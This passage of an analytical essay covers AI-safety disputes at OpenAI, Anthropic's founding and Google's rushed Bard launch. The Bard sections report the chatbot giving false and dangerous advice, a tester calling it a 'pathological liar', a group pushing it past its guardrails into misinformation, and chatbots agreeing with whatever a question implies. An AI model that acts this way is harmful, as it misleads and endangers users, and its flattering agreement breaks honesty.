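Alexandra Eynon, one of Musk's lawyers, cross-examined Achiam briefly. She asked whether he knew that OpenAI's employees were better paid than those of any other start-up in history, and then asked about his own shares. He said they were worth a substantial amount, but he didn't know exactly how much because it changed with the company's valuation. When pressed, he agreed that they were worth more than $10 million. Lopatto and Field instead understood the $10 million as money he had already made by selling shares, and understood that he still held shares worth millions of dollars. According to another account of the trial, his stake was worth more than $50 million.

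By any of these figures, Achiam had a large financial interest in OpenAI winning. He was also a generally loyal witness, telling the jury that the company was deeply committed to safety and that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard. His financial interest and loyalty are good reasons to discount his opinion of OpenAI's safety record, but weaker reasons to doubt his account of the meeting, which had appeared in print three years earlier and which dozens of other people could contradict.

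On 8 July 2026, less than two months after testifying, Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI, as the Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). He had spent almost nine years there and had been chief futurist for less than five months. He was still an employee and a shareholder when he testified, so his later departure does not make his testimony more independent.

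### Why OpenAI told the story

Musk had told the jury that he had been trying to protect humanity from AI for years. He testified that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about the danger and had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. His lawsuit was consistent with this account, since he said he had funded OpenAI so that somebody would develop AI safely.

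Savitt challenged that picture by asking whether anyone other than Musk had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety. He brought up a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Musk and xAI had been fighting, and hinted that racist and sexist training material had affected xAI's chatbot, Grok. Musk answered that reading something racist doesn't make a person racist. Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. "Why would it be a card?" Musk replied, although xAI publishes similar documents and calls them model cards.

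Most of that concerned Musk's conduct after he became a competitor. Achiam's story was more useful to OpenAI because it dated from 2018, when Musk was still a donor and had not yet sued. According to OpenAI, Musk, who described himself as a defender of safety, insulted a safety researcher for asking him about it.

Achiam's objection to a race would apply to any company trying to beat DeepMind, including OpenAI. In another email from the trial, listed by Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Musk's lawyers could have asked Achiam why hurrying towards AGI was reckless when Musk proposed it but acceptable for OpenAI. Having said "based on our understanding at the time", Achiam could have answered that researchers had since learned more. The reports of Eynon's cross-examination do not mention such a question, and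 the judge's limits on testimony about the dangers of AI may have prevented her from asking it.

### Musk's case that losing was the greater danger

Musk had an answer to Achiam, though he gave it badly. He thought the worst outcome was for Google to reach AGI alone. He testified that a profit-making company like Google getting there first and using the technology to wield enormous power would be disastrous. He had been a close friend of Google co-founder Larry Page, and said that after they had talked for many hours about AI safety, he concluded that Page did not care enough about it. Page had called him a "speciesist", meaning that he unfairly preferred humans to machines that might one day have feelings.

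Musk had expressed this fear well before the trial. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In December 2018, ten months after the argument with Achiam, he wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis" [Hassabis]. Musk clearly believed there was a safety reason to compete, and OpenAI's suggestion that he didn't care about safety in those years is unfair.

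The argument for racing goes roughly as follows. Somebody will build AGI whatever the cautious people do, and whoever builds it first will have a great and perhaps permanent advantage. The current leader can't be trusted with that advantage, but a more responsible developer has some chance of overtaking them. Holding back would therefore only leave AGI to the wrong people.

Achiam feared that nobody yet knew how to make the system safe, whereas Musk feared that someone would misuse a system that worked as intended. If Achiam was right, the winner's good intentions would not help much, because the winner could not control what it had built. Brockman had made the same point to Musk weeks earlier, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

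Which worry should come first depends on how much a race raises the risk of an accident and how likely the challenger is to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google without a serious rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and, if it avoids one, a 30% chance of misusing AGI. The total risk is 37%. Now suppose that a race doubles the chance of an accident to 20%, and that the challenger, if it wins, has only a 10% chance of misusing AGI. If the two are equally likely to win, the total risk is 36%, so racing is slightly safer. If the challenger has only a 10% chance of winning, the total risk rises to about 42%, so not racing would have been better.

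By his own estimate, Musk was much closer to the second case. In January 2018 he had told his partners that even with Tesla's resources, the chance of catching Google was small. A small chance of winning is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of accidents, unless the increase is tiny. Musk could have argued that joining the race would add little risk because Google was already going as fast as it could and would not react to one more competitor. That is possible, but a competitor too weak to make Google hurry would also be unlikely to beat it.

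Some people think OpenAI had already made matters worse just by existing. In a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' emails on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that DeepMind had no real competition until Musk's "combative and entrepreneurial instincts" intensified the race. Someone in the same discussion said they would sooner trust Hassabis with their life than either Musk or Altman, which directly challenges the assumption that Google was the wrong company to win.

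Musk's choice of Tesla is a bigger problem for his argument. He told the jury that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and he objected to Google partly because it was a business. But Tesla was also a business, and he had hoped to fund its AI research by selling cars. For him, the main difference must have been that he would be in charge of Tesla. Axios similarly described Savitt's cross-examination as an attempt to show that Musk worried most about safety when "someone else had the wheel".

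Achiam's position also had a gap. He told Musk that a race was unsafe, but he doesn't say in any of the reported testimony what OpenAI or anyone else should have done about Google in the meantime. Waiting until somebody had made AGI safe would have worked only if DeepMind also waited, or if the safety research was finished before DeepMind built AGI.

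## The Microsoft deal and the founding of Anthropic, 2019 to 2020

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team in 2019 and later became vice president of research. His sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune. At the end of 2020 they left with nearly a dozen colleagues and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Many OpenAI employees saw the move as a rebuke of Sam Altman's approach, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report published by Daily Sabah.

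Unlike Achiam, who had objected to what Musk might do elsewhere, the Amodeis objected to how OpenAI itself was being run, particularly to what Altman had promised an investor. But Dario Amodei often pushed OpenAI to go faster.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news stories, so it first released a version less than a tenth of that size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some outside researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and was enjoying the publicity. OpenAI was free to stagger the release because nobody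 was paying for GPT-2 or had a right to it.

OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft and wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about science. In April, a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Amodei helped with the pitch. He evidently did not object to taking Microsoft's money, although many people on his safety team were nervous about what Microsoft might ask for in return.

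Microsoft was also going to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model, and Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. According to Hao, some colleagues doubted this would work, and others wanted to scale up gradually because smaller steps would be more predictable. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. The result was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

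In June 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model over the internet and receive its answers. OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the model, which would have been impossible if it had published GPT-3 for anyone to download. But the API also gave OpenAI a product to sell. In September Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3 itself.

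### What OpenAI had promised

Hao reports that Altman had promised Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology in return for its 2019 investment, and that Amodei's group feared these promises would make it hard to withhold a model that turned out to be unsafe.

With GPT-2, staff who wanted a delay had only to persuade their own managers. Once Microsoft had a right to the next model, a delay might break a contract with the company that supplied the money and computers. Evidence that a model is dangerous is rarely conclusive, so safety staff might have had only a few worrying test results with which to convince a partner that had already paid.

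OpenAI did keep some protection. When it announced the deal, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, which implied that the deal excluded AGI itself. That would not help with a dangerous model that fell short of AGI, the kind OpenAI would be building for years. But Microsoft had its own reputation to protect and might well have agreed to a delay. The worry was reasonable, but it was about what might happen later, since none of the accounts of the split describes a model that OpenAI's safety staff wanted to hold back before the end of 2020 and that Microsoft insisted on having.

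Amodei had a separate complaint, about a clause in OpenAI's charter. He began drafting the charter in early 2018 and argued for weeks with Altman and Brockman to include its most radical promise, that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. People at the company called this "merge and assist". Achiam's argument with Musk had left open the question of what OpenAI should do about Google, and the clause was a partial answer. The promise would let a company in the lead slow down without fear of being overtaken by OpenAI, but only if that company believed OpenAI would keep it.

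Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal in the spring of 2019. The top demand was to preserve merge and assist, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud to him and made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

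Eighty per cent seems too high. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing and to assist, and it could have done both without a legal merger, for instance by halting its own training runs and lending its researchers. Investors also commonly ask for a veto over mergers, since a merger can wipe out the value of their investment. But OpenAI could not have handed over its models and staff to Google if Microsoft objected, and a promise that depends on an investor's consent is less likely to reassure a rival. The more serious allegation is that Altman denied the existence of a term that was written in the contract. If Amodei's account is accurate, Altman either did not know what he was about to sign or was not telling the truth.

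The full contract could show whether the provision existed, but not what Altman said when Amodei confronted him. The 36-page agreement became public when lawyers entered it as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Lopatto and Field noted only its definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

### Amodei's notes and Altman's replies

Amodei's account comes largely from notes he kept for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI", with the subheading "Private: Do Not Share". The notes are part of a collection of more than 200 pages that also includes emails and memos. Colleagues had passed the collection around Silicon Valley, but Farrow and Marantz were the first to describe it publicly.

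Many of the entries concern the founders' motives. Amodei recalled that when he asked Brockman about his priorities, Brockman said he wanted "money and power", which Brockman disputes. Amodei wrote of the period around 2018, "Everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money." He eventually concluded, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

Part of his case was that Altman made conflicting promises. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal describe an example in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. After Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have all confirmed that some such arrangement existed. Altman disputes that he traded it for the job of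 chief executive, and Brockman said that Altman had offered it unprompted and that it was "purely altruistic". The evidence for the second promise is therefore good, but whether it broke the first depends on whether "in charge" meant only managing staff or also included the substantial power that comes with being able to fire the chief executive.

The worst confrontation came some months after the Microsoft deal, when Altman called both Amodeis into a room and accused them of plotting against him. According to Hagey and Jin, he said a senior executive had told him they were encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having made the claim, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. He told The New Yorker that he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused them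 only of "political behavior". The accusation was not absurd, since Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had been on OpenAI's board. But even in Altman's version he accused them of something, and his version does not explain why the executive he cited said she knew nothing about it.

Two publications give similar accounts of the meeting, which makes it more likely that it happened roughly as described. But the accounts may not be independent, because only a few people were in the room and both reports could be based on the Amodeis' version.

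The notes are also harder to classify than an email, because Amodei seems to have written some entries close to the events and others well afterwards, and Farrow and Marantz do not date most of what they quote. He wrote them for himself, apparently without a lawsuit in mind, which makes them more credible. But he was also angry, and he now runs a company that competes with Altman's. The notes are excellent evidence of what Amodei believed but weaker evidence of what Altman said, particularly where Altman does not remember the conversation or remembers it differently.

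The reporters also found no single decisive document. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them describing Amodei's papers, and the memos that Sutskever later sent to the board, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Many of the incidents would be unremarkable on their own, but Amodei argued that they formed a pattern, and that such a pattern is dangerous in the person who will decide whether an AI is safe to release.

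### Why they left

Waters and Kruppa gave the best-known explanation of the split in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, published in the Financial Times in May 2021. Two people familiar with the split told them it grew out of disagreements about OpenAI's direction after it accepted Microsoft's money. Matuschak reproduces the key sentence in *Anthropic AI*.

"People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False," Amodei said in late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He added that there had been a lot of discussion and questions about exactly how to do the deal. He also denied leaving OpenAI because he disliked commercialisation, pointing out that his team had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in selling it. He said he cared about whether OpenAI would develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and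 whether safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

The denial is narrower than it sounds. The Financial Times reported that the group disagreed about OpenAI's direction after the deal, not that they left because they disliked the deal itself. Amodei's talk of vision amounts to much the same thing. His notes also make it hard to believe that the deal was unimportant to him. Even if he wanted the investment, he thought the contract had betrayed most of the charter. He most likely objected to the terms and to how Altman handled them.

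A long memo by Amodei also supports the Financial Times's account. According to Hagey and Jin, he wrote it in his last weeks at OpenAI and divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, in which he included OpenAI, try to improve the world by building and selling products. Public-good companies do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. This fits his claim that he did not oppose commercialisation as such, but he clearly thought OpenAI had too much of it. OpenAI's announcement in December 2020 also supports this account, saying that the new venture would probably focus less on products and more on research.

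Amodei's public explanations have become harsher over the years. In March 2022 he said only that the group wanted an organisation devoted "top to bottom" to its bet on combining scale with safety, in remarks that Matuschak also records. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he had wanted to build a more trusted model. The Decoder later quoted him as saying that it is no use working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere", and reported his complaint that top leaders made the important decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). By then the two companies were competing for customers and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, so he had a commercial reason to question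 OpenAI's honesty. But the notes suggest that he had felt this distrust for years and had been more polite about it in public.

#### Power and credit

The Wall Street Journal article adds motives that Dario Amodei has not emphasised. Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, describe a long feud between him and Brockman. When OpenAI's language models began to look promising, Brockman wanted to work on them and Dario refused. Daniela, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Dario told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman either, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

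The executives also quarreled about recognition. Dario Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He was also annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the charter than he had, discussed it on a podcast. When Altman promoted Amodei in November 2019, Altman emailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of using bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point.

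Sutskever testified under oath on the same subject for Musk's lawsuit. Drew reported on the testimony, which became public in 2025, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever said that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He thought these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, though he admitted that he did not know them precisely. Sutskever was hardly neutral, since he would have lost authority, but he also blamed Altman for giving no clear answer, which was close to what Amodei disliked about Altman.

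When Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In the reported conversation, he did not ask for a safety test, a delay to any model or a change to the Microsoft contract. This is the best evidence that the split was about power, but safety may still have been a major reason for it. Someone who believes the chief executive won't keep his promises has no reason to ask for another, and would sensibly ask for authority that does not depend on him.

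Amodei's feud with Brockman was also partly about safety. In 2017, after hearing a presentation on how OpenAI might help governments coordinate, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao writes that Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. By her account, this is why Amodei saw Altman's secrecy about the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a threat to humanity, though in most companies these would have been ordinary faults in a boss.

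Most of these explanations are compatible. The Microsoft deal gave Amodei a reason to distrust Altman, the distrust made him want more control, and the fights over control made it impossible for the executives to work together. Amodei had helped to raise OpenAI's corporate money, so the group he led cannot have left because it objected on principle to taking it. He was also arguing for the charter's safety clause in 2018, well before he had a company to promote, which does not fit the claim that safety was an excuse for a quarrel about status. It is impossible to establish how much each motive mattered, and he may not know himself.

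### Did Amodei's group speed up the race?

Some critics within the AI safety community think the founders of Anthropic did more than anyone to create the danger they warned about. These critics have a strong case. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his collaborators "ran really hard" with the early GPT work. He insisted on the jump to GPT-3 when colleagues wanted smaller steps. In January 2020 he and several future Anthropic co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, published the scaling laws. These formulas gave competitors a reason to spend more, because they predict how much a model improves as its developer adds data, computing power and parameters.

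The group had reasons for this at the time. In 2017 Amodei's team had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that testing the method on human values required a model good enough to hold a meaningful conversation. He also argued that OpenAI should build bigger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because if somebody was going to build them anyway, a careful developer with a long lead could use the time to make them safe before its rivals caught up. Sutskever had made a similar case for staying ahead in 2017.

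A lead is only useful in this way if the leader keeps its methods secret. Within about six months, OpenAI published the scaling laws, described GPT-3 in a paper and opened the API. Amodei's own group wrote much of what OpenAI published. Hao reports that because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models and researchers at Google and Meta asked for more as well. It is less certain that the models were inevitable. Google had invented the transformer, the design they all depend on, but its executives declined to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. That suggests OpenAI brought the race forward, perhaps by years, though nobody can say how long Google would have waited.

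*Gods and Demons* reports that scaling laws, code generation and human feedback all began as safety projects, and that many people on the safety side came to feel Altman had taken their work and turned it into products. This is partly true, but Amodei says he took part in the commercialisation himself, so he cannot fairly put all the blame on Altman.

Anthropic then became a competitor, which seems to have hurried OpenAI. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. But in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, according to four people cited in a Reuters article in Daily Sabah. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If they are right, Anthropic's work on Claude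 helped bring OpenAI's launch forward by about four months, even though Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude.

Amodei's answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. If a company at the frontier adopts better safety practices and still attracts customers and researchers, he expects its rivals to copy those practices because they want the same customers and researchers. In his view, this changes rivals more than an employee arguing with the boss could, and once every company is copying good practices, it no longer matters which one wins. As an example, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people at other companies pushed for something similar after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about the safeguards that more capable models must have.

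The argument depends on companies copying each other's caution more readily than each other's capabilities, and they plainly copy both. Daily Sabah also reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers to models that reason step by step, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Competition can also weaken safety commitments. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported that Anthropic had revised its scaling policy and no longer promised to hold back a new model unilaterally just because it did not yet know how to make it safe. Anthropic can still choose to hold a model back, but in 2019 Amodei had wanted OpenAI's contract with Microsoft to require restraint so that it would not depend on anyone's choice.

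## Google's reviewers and the launch of Bard, early 2023

By the end of 2022 Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, whose founders had set out to catch Google. ChatGPT answered questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google's search engine, and Mollman (2023) pointed out that Google had the most to lose if people stopped searching there. In December its leaders reportedly declared a "code red". They gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a 2025 Wired investigation. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, remembered the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast".

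In March 2023 two Google reviewers reportedly recommended against releasing the company's chatbot, Bard, but Google released it that month. The New York Times reported that their manager, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from the risk assessment. Gennai says it was never the reviewers' job to recommend whether to release Bard.

### From "code red" to launch

Google already had a language model, LaMDA, which had become famous in 2022 when one of the company's engineers described it as sentient. On Monday 6 February 2023, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced Bard, an "experimental" service built on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the next day, and Google held its own event in Paris on Wednesday.

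Bard's publicity included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 9%. gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement* reports that employees called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley" in internal messages that CNBC saw. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, then admitted in an interview that the technology was not ready to be a product, according to The Week's *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*. His admission is some of the best evidence that Google announced Bard before it was ready, because he was speaking on the record and had every reason to defend the company.

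Google announced Bard about a month before the reviewers gave their opinion. If they opposed the launch, Google would have to back down publicly, with its share price already down and Microsoft ahead.

### What the testers found

Google asked its employees to try Bard before its public release, and roughly 80,000 people helped test it. In April 2023 Bloomberg published some of their reactions. Sommer's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”* reports that Bloomberg had interviewed 18 current and former employees and obtained internal documents. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". When one employee asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave instructions that would have led to a crash. Another employee thought its advice on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

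In February someone wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many of them agreed, according to Endicott, in *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

Having 7,000 readers does not mean that 7,000 people objected. Companies test chatbots to find bad answers, and a few alarming ones do not show how often Bard failed. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google's safety checks worked well and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots. The testers' remarks date from February, so they cannot establish whether Google had fixed the dangerous answers by March, which matters more.

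Former employees told Wired for its 2025 investigation that early prototypes had other faults. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) repeats some of their examples. When a tester asked for the biography of anyone with an Indian name, the prototype described the person as a Bollywood actor. Another former employee asked for a rap about throwing car batteries into the ocean and got lyrics about tying people to the batteries so that they would drown.

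### How the review worked

Gennai had founded Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked new projects against the company's AI Principles, its published rules for what it would and would not build. 9to5Google described three levels of review: the group did the first assessment, senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical matters, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* explains that a product team could request a review before launch.

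Such reviews usually took months, but Google pressed the group to go faster with Bard. Wired reported that the reviewers worked evenings and weekends but still could not keep up with the new models and features. Gennai had also reportedly accepted that some standards could slip. Google scored its products in several categories before release, and a product still had to reach 100% on child safety. She said Google "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness.

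Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the two reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release in their March risk evaluation, because they thought it was not ready and could produce false or dangerous statements despite its safeguards. The same people said Gennai then altered the document to remove the recommendation and make the risks look smaller. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) reports these claims and the replies.

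Bloomberg reported instead that Gennai had "overruled" the evaluation. A manager is entitled to overrule her staff, but removing their conclusion from a document before it reaches the decision-makers is much more serious, because the decision-makers may never learn that anyone objected.

### What Gennai and Google replied

Gennai told Business Insider that she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the resulting analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leads. She said the committee "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". She told Bloomberg that the conditions were further training of the model, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers, and that the decision had not been hers alone. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed.

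A Google representative said the company was pleased with Bard's early reception, and that users and commentators widely recognised that Google had released it "conservatively, with significant caution and limits". Google spokesman Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI Principles.

In these statements, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation, and her point about the reviewers' role sounds more like a reason for removing it. She disputes the claim that she played down the risks, but both accounts could be partly true, since a longer list of risks can still be worded more mildly.

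Her description of the reviewers' role fits poorly with Google's undated summary of its review process, which says, "Reviewers decide whether to pursue or not pursue the AI application under review." But the summary also says that a council of senior executives decides if an application might affect several products. Bard plausibly met that condition, because Google knew that people would use it for search. Before the launch, managers told staff that Bard was not a search tool but that they could not stop anyone from using it as one. The summary does not make clear whether "reviewers" included people as junior as Gennai's two reviewers.

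Gennai is therefore probably right that the two reviewers had no power to block Bard. That does not mean they should have kept their opinion to themselves, or that the committee was better off without it. Unlike the leads on the committee, the reviewers were among the few people in the process who had no products to ship.

In 2025, after Wired reported that Google managers had overruled requests to delay Bard, the company replied that no team with "a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching. This is compatible with the Times's story, though it sounds like a flat denial. If the Responsible Innovation group had no such role, which is more or less what Gennai had said, its objections would not count. They also would not count if two members of the group objected and their manager removed the objection before it became the group's position.

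### Documents and unnamed employees

Google was not a defendant in *Musk v. Altman*, and none of the people involved in the Bard review has had to describe it under oath. The claims about the review rest on journalism, and the evidence is strongest for the less serious ones.

| Claim | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found false and dangerous answers | Screenshots of internal discussions and interviews (Bloomberg) | No specific denial |
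| Two reviewers recommended blocking Bard | Two unnamed people (the Times) | Gennai: reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed |
| Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks | The same two people (the Times) | Gennai: she added risks and passed the analysis on |
| Managers overruled requests to delay the launch | Wired's interviews, 2025 | Google: no team with a say recommended against launching |

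HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless* reports that Bloomberg's reporters had reviewed the screenshots themselves, citing the "cringe-worthy" remark and the warning about landing a plane as examples. The message calling Bard worse than useless probably came from a document too, since Bloomberg quoted it and reported how many people had seen it.

The Times based its account of the alteration on people who knew the process, not on the assessment itself. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version the committee received could quickly confirm or refute that account, but neither version is public. Gennai's statement confirms that the reviewers assessed Bard, that she changed what they wrote and that she sent the result upwards, so the remaining dispute is about what she changed.

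Bloomberg also reported that Google's AI ethics staff felt "disempowered and demoralized", and that they had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill the tools. Schoon's *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'* quotes this report along with Google's reply about investing in the teams, which does not address the claims. Nobody in the reported accounts says who gave the instruction, and without a name or a message it is hard to know whether it was company policy or came from one impatient manager.

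Wired's investigation supports the earlier reports on the main points. Its reporters spoke to more than 50 current and former employees, including Hsiao, and heard again about the hurried reviews and overruled objections. Some of these employees may have talked to the Times or Bloomberg two years before, so the confirmation is weaker than it would be from 50 new sources. Hsiao's account of the 100 days is more useful, because she gave it under her own name and was in charge of the work. A 100-day period starting with the code red in December would have ended at about the time Google opened Bard to the public.

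### An ordinary kind of harm

The reviewers feared that Bard would give people false information and that somebody would act on it and get hurt. They were not afraid of AGI, unlike Joshua Achiam, who had warned Elon Musk about a system that nobody knew how to make safe, and Dario Amodei, who had worried about a contract that might one day force OpenAI to release such a system. Bard was dangerous because it was inaccurate. Making it more accurate would reduce that danger, for example by improving its advice on scuba diving, whereas the fear about AGI grows as the system gets more capable.

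Testers could also find bad answers from Bard before launch, and Google could correct them afterwards. A bad answer might seriously injure one person, or many people in separate accidents, but Google could still withdraw the product. This made the reviewers' warning much easier to check than Achiam's, and a commercial launch much easier to defend as an experiment.

Both kinds of warning involve the same competitive pressure. A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) in February that the company had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". If a company will cut a review from months to weeks in response to a rival's product when the danger is bad diving advice, it could do the same when the danger is greater. But this is an inference about how companies behave, and the two reviewers are not reported to have made it.

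### After the launch

Google opened Bard in March to people who had joined a waiting list. Within weeks, a non-profit group had tested it and got it to produce misinformation on 8 out of 10 topics, according to *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023). This only partly supports the reviewers' view that the safeguards were too weak, because the group was trying to get false statements out of Bard, while the reviewers and testers were also worried about people who asked an innocent question and believed the answer.

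In April, a writer at HotHardware asked Bard why the Boston Bruins had lost an ice hockey game the night before. Bard gave a sensible explanation that included a wrong statistic. The writer also asked about Bard's dangerous advice on planes and diving, and the chatbot agreed that the advice could lead to injury or death. That reply is not evidence, because a chatbot will often agree with whatever a question implies.

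None of these accounts describes anyone who was hurt by following Bard's advice. That is weak evidence in Google's favour, and the waiting list and disclaimers may have helped prevent injuries. It does not show that the reviewers were wrong, because they had assessed a risk, and a risk can be real even if no harm follows. Injuries of this sort would also be hard to trace to a chatbot.

The pressure on Google continued in April, when Alphabet's shares fell again after reports that Samsung might replace Google with Bing on its phones. The switch could have cost Google a deal worth an estimated $3 billion. The Information later reported that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish in a day, and that work that might once have taken a quarter now took a week. The pace invigorated some staff and startled others at a company known for excessive caution.

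In February 2024 Google renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini (Liedtke, 2024). Gemini's image generator led to a similar argument. According to Wired, employees who tested it before release found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged the product team to block images of people altogether. Google released the feature with people included, and users soon found that it drew racially diverse Nazis. Google seems to have overcorrected for the fault the testers reported, and it then removed images of people, as they had recommended. The testers had not predicted this failure, but their advice would have prevented it, which makes this a clearer case than Bard of a warning that Google would have done well to follow.

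Gennai stopped leading the Responsible Innovation group around the same time. Google moved 90% of the group to the trust and safety team in its global affairs division, and employees questioned whether the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. In August 2026 Google was preparing to move a DeepMind AI responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose its independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

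## The removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

Unlike the reviewers who objected to Bard but could not stop it, OpenAI's directors had power over their chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back.

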